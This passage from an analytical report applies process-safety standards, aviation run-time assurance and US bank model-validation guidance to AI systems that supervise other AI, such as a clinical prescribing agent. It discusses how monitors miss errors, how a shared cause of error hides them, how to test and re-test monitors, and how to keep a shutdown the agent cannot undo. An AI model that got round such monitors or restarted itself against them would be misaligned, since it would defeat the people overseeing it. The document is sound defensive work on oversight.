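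The standards divide it into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first three columns below follow *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from The 61508 Association, an industry group. The last column converts each band into a sensitivity by treating every error of a monitored system as a demand and every miss as a failure.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Equivalent sensitivity |
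|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A supervisory AI with a sensitivity of 95 per cent fails on 5 per cent of demands, which puts it in the lowest SIL band. Whether that is good enough depends on the hazard. If the heart agent makes serious errors in 3 per cent of outputs, or 300 in every 10,000, this supervisor misses 15 of them. A hospital that would accept only one needs a 300-fold reduction, which means SIL 2 and a sensitivity of about 99.7 per cent.

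Requiring a still higher level is rarely the best answer. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), tells designers to avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can, because they are hard to achieve and maintain. It tells them to consider making the process itself safer or adding other layers of protection. A hospital could likewise stop the agent from changing the most dangerous drugs, which would be much easier than proving that a supervisor catches 99.99 per cent of mistakes.

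The SIL table makes a supervisory AI look more reliable than it should, because IEC 61508 applies the probability of failure on demand only to systems that a plant needs no more than once a year. For busier systems it counts dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the heart agent produced its 10,000 outputs in a month, 15 misses would be one every two days, about 2,000 times the SIL 1 limit. Most misses would do far less harm than a burst reactor, but a hospital still needs to limit the number of misses per month as well as the share.

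The calculations behind a SIL also concern random hardware failures. In the 61508 Association's example, a valve develops a hidden dangerous fault about 2.1 times per million hours, and the plant tests it once a year. A fault stays hidden for six months on average, or 4,380 hours, so the valve is out of action about 0.9 per cent of the time. A stuck valve fails in any emergency, whereas a language model's misses depend on the case and come from its training and design instead of wear. Engineers call such failures systematic, and according to IEC 61511, many of their causes can only be assessed qualitatively. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes how developers should write and check safety software, so a supervisor could not qualify for a SIL on a test score alone.

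### How many known errors a test needs

A test score is still necessary, and the mathematics is simple when the supervisor makes no mistakes. If its sensitivity is s, it will catch n independent errors in a row with probability sⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its sensitivity exceeds s, testers need enough errors that a supervisor with a sensitivity of only s would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

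sⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln s

The last column of the next table shows how many outputs experts would have to review to find that many natural errors if the monitored system makes serious errors in 3 per cent of outputs.

| Sensitivity to be shown | Known errors needed, with no misses | Outputs to review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | about 970 |
| 95% | 59 | about 2,000 |
| 99% | 299 | about 10,000 |
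| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 1 million |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as much work. Planting errors removes most of the reviewing, but someone still has to write 2,995 distinct, realistic errors.

A test that allows no misses often fails good supervisors. If the test uses 59 errors to show a sensitivity of 95 per cent, a supervisor with a true sensitivity of 99 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of catching them all. A test that uses 181 errors and allows up to four misses is just as strict with a bad supervisor, but passes the good one about 96 per cent of the time. Testers have to choose the number of errors and allowed misses in advance, because a team that may add cases after each failure can keep going until it passes.

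A supervisor that flags everything would also pass, so testers need a separate set of correct outputs. To show a specificity of 99.3 per cent, the supervisor must check 427 correct outputs without a false alarm. At that specificity, about four in five of its flags on the heart agent's outputs would be right. Plant engineers face the same trade-off, and IEC 61511 requires them to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, which are shutdowns when nothing is wrong.

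These sample sizes depend on three assumptions. The test errors have to be representative of those the monitored system will make, since catching 299 tenfold dosing errors reveals little about whether the supervisor can catch drug interactions. The test errors also have to be independent. If testers write ten variants of each of 30 errors, and results within each set of variants have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, too few to show even a 95 per cent detection rate. The supervisor and the system it monitors also have to stay the same.

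The third assumption fails when a model is updated because a language model, unlike a valve, may change overnight. IEC 61511 requires a plant to document, review and approve every change to a shutdown system except like-for-like replacement, and suggests a new safety assessment after modification. A new version of a language model is not a like-for-like replacement, even if the vendor keeps the name. If the model were updated monthly, renewing a claim of 99 per cent sensitivity would require testing it on 299 errors every month.

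Reusing a secret test set saves writing a new one, but each failed test gives the developers a hint about its contents. A hospital can prevent much of this leakage by insisting on a fixed version and accepting updates only a few times a year. The heart agent would need the same restrictions on versions and updates.

Even an unaltered shutdown system needs periodic proof tests, and these miss some faults. The 61508 Association analyses a valve test that includes stroking the valve and timing its movement but does not check for internal leaks. Such leaks account for 15 per cent of the valve's failures, so the test covers 85 per cent. Allowing for imperfect tests lowered the estimated risk reduction of the association's example system from 717-fold to 295-fold. Planting errors for a live supervisor to catch is a kind of proof test, and its coverage is the share of real mistakes that resemble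 the planted ones.

### Keeping shutdown apart from control

A shutdown system that scores well in testing is no help if the fault that upsets the process also disables it. IEC 61511 therefore requires a plant's control system to be separate from the shutdown system and independent enough not to compromise it, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The two may still exchange operating information. If one system performs both safety and ordinary functions, neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can be allowed to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. By the same principle, engineers who can reprogram the heart agent should not be able to change its supervisor.

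The standard forbids the control system and the shutdown system from sharing an instrument unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If both read one pressure sensor and it sticks at 10 bar, the control system may keep feeding the reactor and the shutdown system will not stop it. The patient's bathroom scale presents the same problem for ADVOCATE. Stanford would have to estimate how often the readings are wrong and what the two agents would do with a wrong one, but it would not necessarily have to give every patient a second scale.

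The Bureau of Indian Standards text also allows a plant to count a control system that does not meet the standard as one layer of protection, but only to credit it with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. Hospitals and banks could similarly assume by default that a supervisory AI without independent validation catches fewer than nine in ten errors, whatever its vendor claims.

Before building a shutdown system, engineers have to write down its trip points, how quickly it must act, who may override it and how staff restart the plant. They also have to define the safe state for each function and identify safe states that become dangerous in combination. One unit may be able to vent gas to the flare safely, but ten units venting at once would overload it. ARPA-H does not define its safe mode, which would create the same problem if it handed every patient to the clinicians at once.

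Two other defaults in IEC 61511 would suit ADVOCATE. The first requires a manual way to shut down the process that does not depend on the shutdown system's own logic, which would let a clinician stop the heart agent even if the supervisor had frozen. The second keeps the process in its safe state until someone resets it, so the agent could not restart itself.

### Putting a number on common causes

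Separation is never complete, so engineers estimate the remaining dependence with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate. If a valve fails at rate λ, it fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and together with its duplicate at rate βλ.

The 61508 Association's example has two valves, either of which can stop the flow. With the association's failure rates and formulas, a single valve would fail on about 0.95 per cent of demands. Adding a second would cut this to about 0.012 per cent if the two never failed from the same cause, a nearly 80-fold improvement. If 10 per cent of valve failures come from shared causes (a beta factor of 10 per cent), the pair fails on 0.105 per cent of demands. This is only a ninefold improvement, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of those failures.

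Engineers have often assumed beta factors that are too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and counted the hidden dangerous failures that shared a cause.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Beta factor in 2013 handbook | Beta factor now suggested |
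|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested figures are lower than the raw shares, presumably in part because the team counted components as failing together even when they served different safety functions. The figures also varied widely between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. But the difference from the handbook matters, because the pair of valves in the example would fall in the SIL 3 band with a beta factor of 5 per cent and in SIL 2 with 12 per cent.

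When safety devices fail together, the cause is often mundane. On one installation, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire, probably because a recent overhaul had left air in the hydraulic lines that powered them all. A technician who calibrates every transmitter on a vessel can make the same mistake on each. Hauge and colleagues also warn that using different kinds of equipment gives technicians less practice with each kind. A hospital that bought AI supervisors from two vendors would likewise need staff who understood both.

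When field data are lacking, engineers can estimate beta with a checklist in IEC 61508. The checklist has 37 questions in eight groups, including physical separation, diversity of design, maintenance procedures, training and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a beta factor of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the electronics that make the decision, or 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves.

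The checklist is less precise than its output suggests. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, point out that there is no information on the basis for the scores. Hauge and colleagues add that a plant can improve the separation of its equipment without changing the result. The checklist's maximum result, 10 per cent, is also below every figure Hauge and colleagues suggest. Govardhan Rao and colleagues propose 33 more questions and a ceiling of 10, 20 or 30 per cent depending on the organisation's safety culture, but they do not test their method against failure records.

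Many of the questions transfer easily to AI. The extended checklist covers whether different people designed the two channels without communicating, whether the channels use different physical principles, and whether different staff maintain them at different times. A version for supervisory AI could cover foundation models, training data, record feeds and the clinicians who supplied feedback. ADVOCATE would do badly on the communication question because its teams have to cooperate closely.

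The points would be harder to transfer, because nobody has failure records for pairs of clinical AIs. On one of Kohli's tasks, the errors of nine AI judges had a correlation of 0.44. If a shared fault caused all their joint errors, and each judge was wrong 10 per cent of the time, the beta factor would be about 46 per cent, more than twice the highest figure in the table. Hard cases probably explain some of that correlation, so 46 per cent is an upper limit. Even so, the correlation is a reason not to adopt the 1 to 10 per cent range used for valves. Ghanem and Al-Bander nevertheless base grades for AI auditors on the beta factor.

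A cause of error that the supervisor shares with the system it monitors is worse than one shared between two duplicate supervisors, because it both produces the error and keeps the supervisor from catching it. IEC 61511 warns of this in plants where the control and shutdown systems use similar equipment. Suppose that a supervisor catches 95 per cent of ordinary errors, but that 10 per cent of the heart agent's errors come from a misreading that the supervisor shares. The supervisor misses those errors, so it catches 85.5 per cent overall and falls short of SIL 1, the lowest band. Such a supervisor drops below SIL 1 once about 5 per cent of the agent's errors have a shared cause.

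### Assessors whose independence rises with the stakes

A plant's own engineers have reasons to be lenient when they complete a checklist, so the standards require someone else to review the work. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a company that sells such reviews, reproduces the IEC 61508 scale of how independent the assessor must be at each safety integrity level (SIL). An independent person can assess a SIL 1 system. At SIL 2 an independent person may be enough, but an independent department is preferable. SIL 3 requires an independent department or, preferably, an independent organisation, and SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

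*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), US government guidance based on IEC 61508, defines an independent person as someone separate from the activities being assessed, with no direct responsibility for them. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, an independent organisation can be a unit inside the same company if it has separate management and resources, while a small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person.

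Such a scale would let a hospital match the cost of a review to the danger. A supervisor that checks appointment bookings might need only a reviewer from another team, while one that releases prescriptions without a clinician might need an outside body. The hospital should set the reviewer's level of independence by how much it needs the supervisor to reduce risk. If it used the supervisor's measured sensitivity instead, the weakest supervisors would get the least independent review.

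IEC 61511 requires at least one assessment before the hazard is present, which for a clinical agent means before it sees its first patient. The assessors can demand all relevant information, a right that would be hard to enforce against the supplier of a commercial foundation model. The tools that developers use to build and test the system also need assessment. An AI judge that grades the supervisor's answers is such a tool, so its errors would have to be measured before anyone relied on its grades.

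### Bounding a complex system in flight

Aviation usually relies on design-time assurance, which means gathering evidence during development that a system will behave correctly. Assessing everything in advance becomes impractical when the software is very complex. ASTM International, a standards body with members from industry and government, describes an alternative called run-time assurance in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021).

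Run-time assurance allows an aircraft to use a complex function that nobody has fully verified, provided that a safety monitor supervises it. According to ASTM International, the monitor observes the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is malfunctioning or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function, such as a climb or a return to base.

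According to NASA slides, the standard grew out of the agency's work on small drones between 2015 and 2017, including systems to avoid the ground, stay inside a permitted area and make forced landings. The first edition, from October 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 revision's title refers to aircraft systems in general. Regulators and manufacturers have both taken part. Engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing helped write a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the reasons for the revision.

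The method moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor and the recovery function. Suppose a monitor blocks any dose of a drug above a limit that depends on the patient's kidney function. With 120 possible kidney results and 100 possible doses, a computer can check all 12,000 combinations in seconds. Because the test covers every possible input, there is no need for a statistical sample of 2,995 errors. The test verifies only that the monitor applies the rule correctly, so doctors still have to show that the rule itself is right.

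Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the idea to machine learning. The architecture is meant to keep any unexpected behaviour by the learned component from affecting safety, ideally with a mathematical proof that it does. The architecture can do this only if the monitor's limits cover every dangerous behaviour and the recovery function works from any state in which the monitor might trigger it.

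A language model that supervises another language model does not fit this pattern, because it is also a complex function that nobody can check exhaustively. In Stanford's three-stage design, the rule-based screen could serve as a run-time monitor, but the auditing agent could not. Recovery is also harder in a hospital ward than in an aircraft, since delaying a dose change can itself harm the patient.

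### The F-16 and needless interventions

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014 to protect pilots from their own mistakes. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes over, flies the manoeuvre and gives back control. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona.

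The designers of the fighter jet's collision-avoidance system required it first to do no harm, second to avoid impeding the pilot, and third to avoid collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon distrust a system that kept taking the controls away.

The designers could keep needless interventions rare because physics determines the last safe moment to pull up. An aircraft travelling at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive loses about 210 metres of height in a pull-up of this kind, and another 125 metres for every second of delay. A system that acted three seconds early would take control 375 metres higher than necessary, and would interrupt many dives from which the pilot was about to recover. Waiting reduces protection somewhat, because it leaves less room for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position.

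In decisions about patients or borrowers, people can rarely calculate the last safe moment to intervene. A hospital can still copy the practice of setting a limit on needless interventions before tuning the supervisor to catch more errors. At the 99.3 per cent specificity mentioned earlier, a supervisor would hold 68 correct outputs in every 10,000.

Hospitals may need a different order of priorities, though. An unnecessary pull-up in a formation of jets can be dangerous, while an unnecessary hold on a prescription usually takes a clinician a few minutes to clear. Hospitals can therefore tolerate more false alarms than fighter pilots can, if they have enough staff to handle them.

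### What the standards say about AI

The shutdown standards predate modern AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults while a system is running, and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Developers can still use it if they justify the choice and their assessor agrees. Fault correction has little to do with a language model that checks prescriptions, so the entry is not a judgment for or against supervisory AI.

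The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published their first joint guidance in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, discusses three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements that a company could be certified against.

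Run-time assurance favours the second of those uses. A supervisory AI belongs under the first, but the equipment it guards is also an AI. The list has no separate entry for that combination, in which the safety function and the system it guards may have learned the same mistakes.

ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller document with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440). It will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The committee registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part had reached the committee-draft stage by spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. A committee draft can still change substantially before publication.

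According to a proposal, ISO/IEC intends the TS 22440 series to cover all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, and to consider how security threats affect safety. The proposal also extends the third use, designing safety functions, to include verifying them, so the series would also cover AI judges. Until the requirements part is final, a buyer who wants a supervisor "certified to TS 22440" has no settled requirements to cite in the contract.

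### Errors without a trip point

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan or an AI settles on the wrong diagnosis, the mistake lies in how the system weighed the facts, and no instrument reading crosses a set limit to reveal it. Competent reviewers may also disagree about whether it was a mistake, as the physicians in the Nairobi study often did. This is the strongest reason to doubt that methods from reactors and aircraft can work for regulated decisions, and the doubt is justified for most errors of judgement.

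Some errors cross a measurable limit. A dose can exceed the maximum for a patient's kidney function, or an agent can increase the dose of a drug that raises potassium when the patient's level is already too high. A lender's system can approve repayments larger than the borrower's income, or refuse someone who meets every published criterion. Programmers can turn each of these rules into a trip point and test it at the boundary.

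Process engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, such as closing the feed at 12 bar, rather than one to the whole plant. A hospital could similarly require SIL 2 performance for blocking doses above the limit for a patient's kidney function, and report a measured sensitivity, without a SIL, for the AI that looks for errors of judgement. Nobody could then cite the dose rule's excellent record as evidence that the rest of the monitor is reliable.

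Rules may cover only a small share of serious errors. If they cover 30 per cent and never fail, and the AI catches 80 per cent of the remainder, the two together catch 86 per cent, which is below SIL 1. Even if the AI caught 95 per cent of the remainder, the rules would have to cover more than 80 per cent of all serious errors for the combination to reach SIL 2. A trip point is also only as reliable as its inputs. The kidney rule will allow a harmful dose if the laboratory has filed someone else's result under the patient's name.

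A bank can set trip points for groups of loan decisions even when it has none for individual decisions. Suppose it receives 100 applications a month from each of 50 districts and normally refuses 20 per cent. It could start a review whenever refusals in a district reach 32 in a month. Chance alone would trigger about two reviews a year across all the districts. If the refusal rate in one district doubled to 40 per cent, the bank would detect the change in the first month about 96 per cent of the time. But the review would not show which of the 40 refusals were wrong, and the increase might be due to a factory closure that had left many applicants without a wage.

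## How US banks validate models, including models that watch other models

A bank that set a limit on refusals in each district would normally ask someone other than the limit's designers to test it. US banks have long employed model validators for such testing, because a faulty model can misprice thousands of loans before anyone notices. The validators' tests and the bank's policies and records on its models together make up model risk management.

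Three federal agencies oversee model validation at US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. For 15 years their main guidance was a document bankers call SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with looser guidance that excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). In November the OCC issued a separate AI framework for its bank examiners.

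### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a credit model turns an applicant's income and debts into a probability of default. The inputs could include expert opinions, as long as the output was quantitative.

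Validation had three parts. The first was conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design and data suited its purpose. For the credit model, validators might ask whether five years of data without a recession can predict defaults during one. The second was ongoing monitoring, which checked whether the model still worked as applicants and the economy changed, and whether staff ran it as its designers intended. The third was outcomes analysis, which compared the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, about 40 should default. If 60 do, the validators have to find out whether the model is wrong or something else, such as the closure of a large local employer, caused the extra defaults.

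All three parts of validation also apply to an AI that checks a lending model's decisions. The review of conceptual soundness would examine the reasons for expecting the AI to catch the lending model's mistakes, which are weak if both use the same foundation model. Monitoring would show if the number of decisions it flags had halved in a month. Outcomes analysis would estimate its sensitivity and specificity, although a bank rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender can find out by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, but it must wait months or years for the results and bear the losses.

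Banks already use one model to check another through benchmarking, in which validators compare a model's estimates with those of an alternative model. SR 11-7 treated benchmarking as part of ongoing monitoring. The comparison is less informative when the two models share data, such as loan records from the same boom years.

The central principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. It depended on three conditions:

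- **Incentives.** Validators have more reason to criticise a model if they work separately from its developers, and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. A validator whose bonus rises with new lending has a reason to approve the model.
- **Competence.** Validators need the technical knowledge to take the model apart.
- **Influence.** Validators need enough authority, and enough support from senior managers, to have their findings acted on.

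A validator who meets only two of these conditions may achieve nothing. For example, an expert on a fixed salary might find that a supervisory AI misses a third of wrongful loan refusals, but that finding won't help applicants if the head of lending can launch the AI anyway.

SR 11-7 treated independence as a way to get validators' incentives right, not as an end in itself. The agencies generally wanted validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result.

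The same conditions can apply to a supervisory AI, with some adjustment. Its influence is its power to hold a decision, and its competence is its measured sensitivity and specificity. The AI earns no bonus, but its developer may benefit if it flags few decisions. The conditions do not cover technical independence.

### What changed in April 2026

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, announced the new guidance and listed the documents the OCC was rescinding, including the 2011 guidance, the OCC's own handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering work. On the same day, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which contains the same text as the new OCC guidance.

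The agencies kept the three parts of validation and effective challenge, but changed the conditions for effective challenge. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the text, challengers need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to bring about change. Incentives are no longer among the conditions, but later in the text the agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest.

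The agencies add that the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable, because a separate department whose staff do not understand language models can write a long report and still miss a model's flaws. But rigour is harder to verify from outside the bank. Outsiders can quickly check whom validators report to, but they need expertise and access to the tests to judge rigour. If a bank moves its validators into the development team, it can still describe their reviews as rigorous, and few outsiders could contradict it.

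The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" and a new size threshold among the guidance's main changes. A method now has to be "complex" to count as a model, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

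The new text sets no enforceable standards and states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated its credit model would therefore have to show that the omission was an unsafe practice or broke a law.

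The agencies want banks to assess the risk from all their models together, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies" that could affect several models at once. Safety engineers would call this common-cause failure, and it is directly relevant to AI that supervises other AI. The agencies do not specify how to measure it.

### Whether a language-model supervisor is covered

In another footnote, the agencies say generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The principles do apply to other AI models, but the agencies don't define "generative" or "agentic".

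If a bank copied Stanford's three-stage supervisor to check its loan decisions, the guidance would cover only the outlier filter, which counts as a model because it uses statistics to score how unusual a refusal is. The rule-based screen, which compares each refusal with the bank's published criteria, would not be covered because it is deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it. The auditing agent reads the file, investigates and writes out its reasons. It is more complex than the other two stages and the hardest to test, but the guidance would not cover it because it is both generative and agentic.

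A language model that returns only a risk score between 0 and 100 is a harder case. On the more natural reading it is out of scope, because the underlying model is still generative and brings the same problems of vendor updates and sensitivity to wording. A bank could argue that it is in scope because it turns data into a quantitative estimate, as a credit model does, and generates nothing. A small classifier trained only to sort loan files into two groups would be in scope, even if it used some of the same mathematics.

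A conventional credit model is therefore covered, while the language model that a bank uses to check it is not.

For systems outside the guidance, the agencies expect a bank's existing risk management to determine what controls are needed. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the matter, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts.

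### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examining banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and does not imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework focuses on the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

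The framework has 16 components under six pillars. The middle column below follows National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. The last column applies each pillar to a hypothetical AI that supervises loan decisions.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Question about a loan supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May it release a refusal, or only hold one? |
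| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | Can the bank trace and reopen refusals that it wrongly passed? |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Who can change its threshold or its instructions? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which manager answers for its misses? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | Do loan decisions stop when it is offline? |
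| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Who last measured its sensitivity, and when? |

The OCC also offers examiners four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors they are based on: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the output, and where the system comes from.

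Tier 1 (critical) covers systems with considerable autonomy and a potentially large effect on customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions among the OCC's examples. Tier 2 (high) includes AI-assisted loan underwriting and messages to customers that an agent starts on its own. Tier 4 covers tools under full human control that handle no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), and Tier 3 covers systems between Tiers 2 and 4. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for any tier.

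A supervisory AI should be in at least the same tier as the system it watches. If a bank has stopped having people approve each loan because it relies on the supervisor, every error the supervisor misses has the full consequences of a wrong loan decision. A bank could easily choose too low a tier, because the supervisor sends no money and speaks to no customers and so may look like an internal tool. Adding a supervisor also should not by itself move the lending system to a lower tier, since the OCC's factors give credit for oversight by people. The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who watches and can intervene, and expects either to have the expertise, information and time to do it properly.

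The OCC doubts that a single validation before launch is enough for these systems. Steptoe reports that point-in-time validation may be inadequate when a system gives varying outputs, or when its behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications. A bank can check for such changes with a small monthly test. Suppose validators measured a supervising model's sensitivity at 95 per cent in January, and a vendor's update in March lowers it to 85 per cent. If the bank plants 100 errors every month and investigates whenever the model misses ten or more, it has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting the drop in the first month. If sensitivity had stayed at 95 per cent, the test would trigger an investigation by chance about once every three years.

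The OCC also expects more of consequential systems. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that higher-consequence uses "may warrant" several measures, including "more independent validation". This could mean more validation by independent reviewers or reviewers who are more independent. Process-safety engineers avoid this ambiguity by grading independence on a scale from an independent person to an independent organisation.

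None of the 16 framework components listed in the contents of OCC (2026) is about AI that supervises other AI. The closest are those on performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit and independent challenge. A separate analysis in National Law Review lists tests judged by a language model as evidence for the assurance pillar. Such a judge usually grades test answers rather than approving or blocking live loan decisions. The framework's circuit breakers and kill switches are closer to live supervision, and a bank could let a supervisory AI trigger them. The bank would then have to show examiners how often the trigger fails.

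According to Steptoe, the framework creates no new supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A vendor therefore could not accurately cite it as grounds for advertising a supervisory AI as "OCC compliant." The framework covers only institutions that the OCC supervises, and the OCC plans to keep revising it. The law firms that describe it nevertheless advise banks to prepare for questions along its lines. These firms have a commercial interest in giving such advice, but it is reasonable because examiners can still enforce the laws on lending and safe banking.

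### Estimating misses from what a monitor passed

US law requires banks to look for money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. Banks have long used software that scans millions of transactions and raises alerts, and investigators decide which alerts to report. These systems monitor customers rather than other models, but they pose the same measurement problem as a supervisory AI. It is hard to tell how much suspicious activity they miss, because investigators see only the transactions that raised alerts.

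Banks look for missed cases with below-threshold sampling, which many practitioners call below-the-line testing. Suppose a rule flags any customer whose cash deposits reach $8,000 in a week. Testers lower the limit to $7,000 on past data and sample the customers the rule would newly have flagged. They mix these cases with ordinary alerts so that investigators cannot tell which are which. If several of the sampled cases warrant a report, the limit was too high.

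Reviewers can estimate a monitor's sensitivity by checking a random sample of the outputs it passed. In a hypothetical case, a supervisory AI flags 285 real errors and passes 9,230 outputs. Reviewers examine 600 of the passed outputs and find one error.

estimated misses = errors found × (outputs passed ÷ outputs sampled) = 1 × (9,230 ÷ 600) ≈ 15

estimated sensitivity = 285 ÷ (285 + 15) = 95%

The estimate rests on a single error, so it is very uncertain. One error in a sample of 600 is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with as many as 85 or so misses among the 9,230 outputs, which would make the sensitivity 285 ÷ 370, or about 77 per cent. The error the reviewers found could also be the only miss, which would put the sensitivity above 99 per cent. If a bank reports "95 per cent" without this interval, readers can't tell that the supervisor may miss nearly a quarter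 of errors.

Finding no errors would not help much, because the lower end of the interval would still be about 83 per cent. If reviewers examined 3,000 passed outputs and found five errors, the estimate would stay at about 95 per cent, but the interval would narrow to between 90 and 98 per cent. At five minutes per output, the review would take 250 hours instead of 50.

Banks sample close to the threshold because it finds more errors per hour, but the results mainly help them decide whether to move the threshold. Suppose reviewers do 400 of their 600 reviews on the 1,000 outputs with scores just below the threshold, and the other 200 on the remaining 8,230. Even if those 200 contain no errors, the 8,230 could still contain about 150. This is a serious weakness for a supervisory AI, because an error that it shares with the monitored system will probably get a reassuring score, far from the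 threshold. At least part of the sample therefore has to be random.

The reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only half the errors they see, as the second physician in Nairobi did, the one error they found represents about two in the sample and 31 among all the passed outputs, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 90 per cent. False alarms distort the estimate more. If reviewers wrongly flag one correct output in a hundred, they will report about six false errors in the sample alongside the real one, and the estimated number of misses will be over 100 instead of 15. A second reviewer should check each apparent miss before anyone multiplies it by 15.

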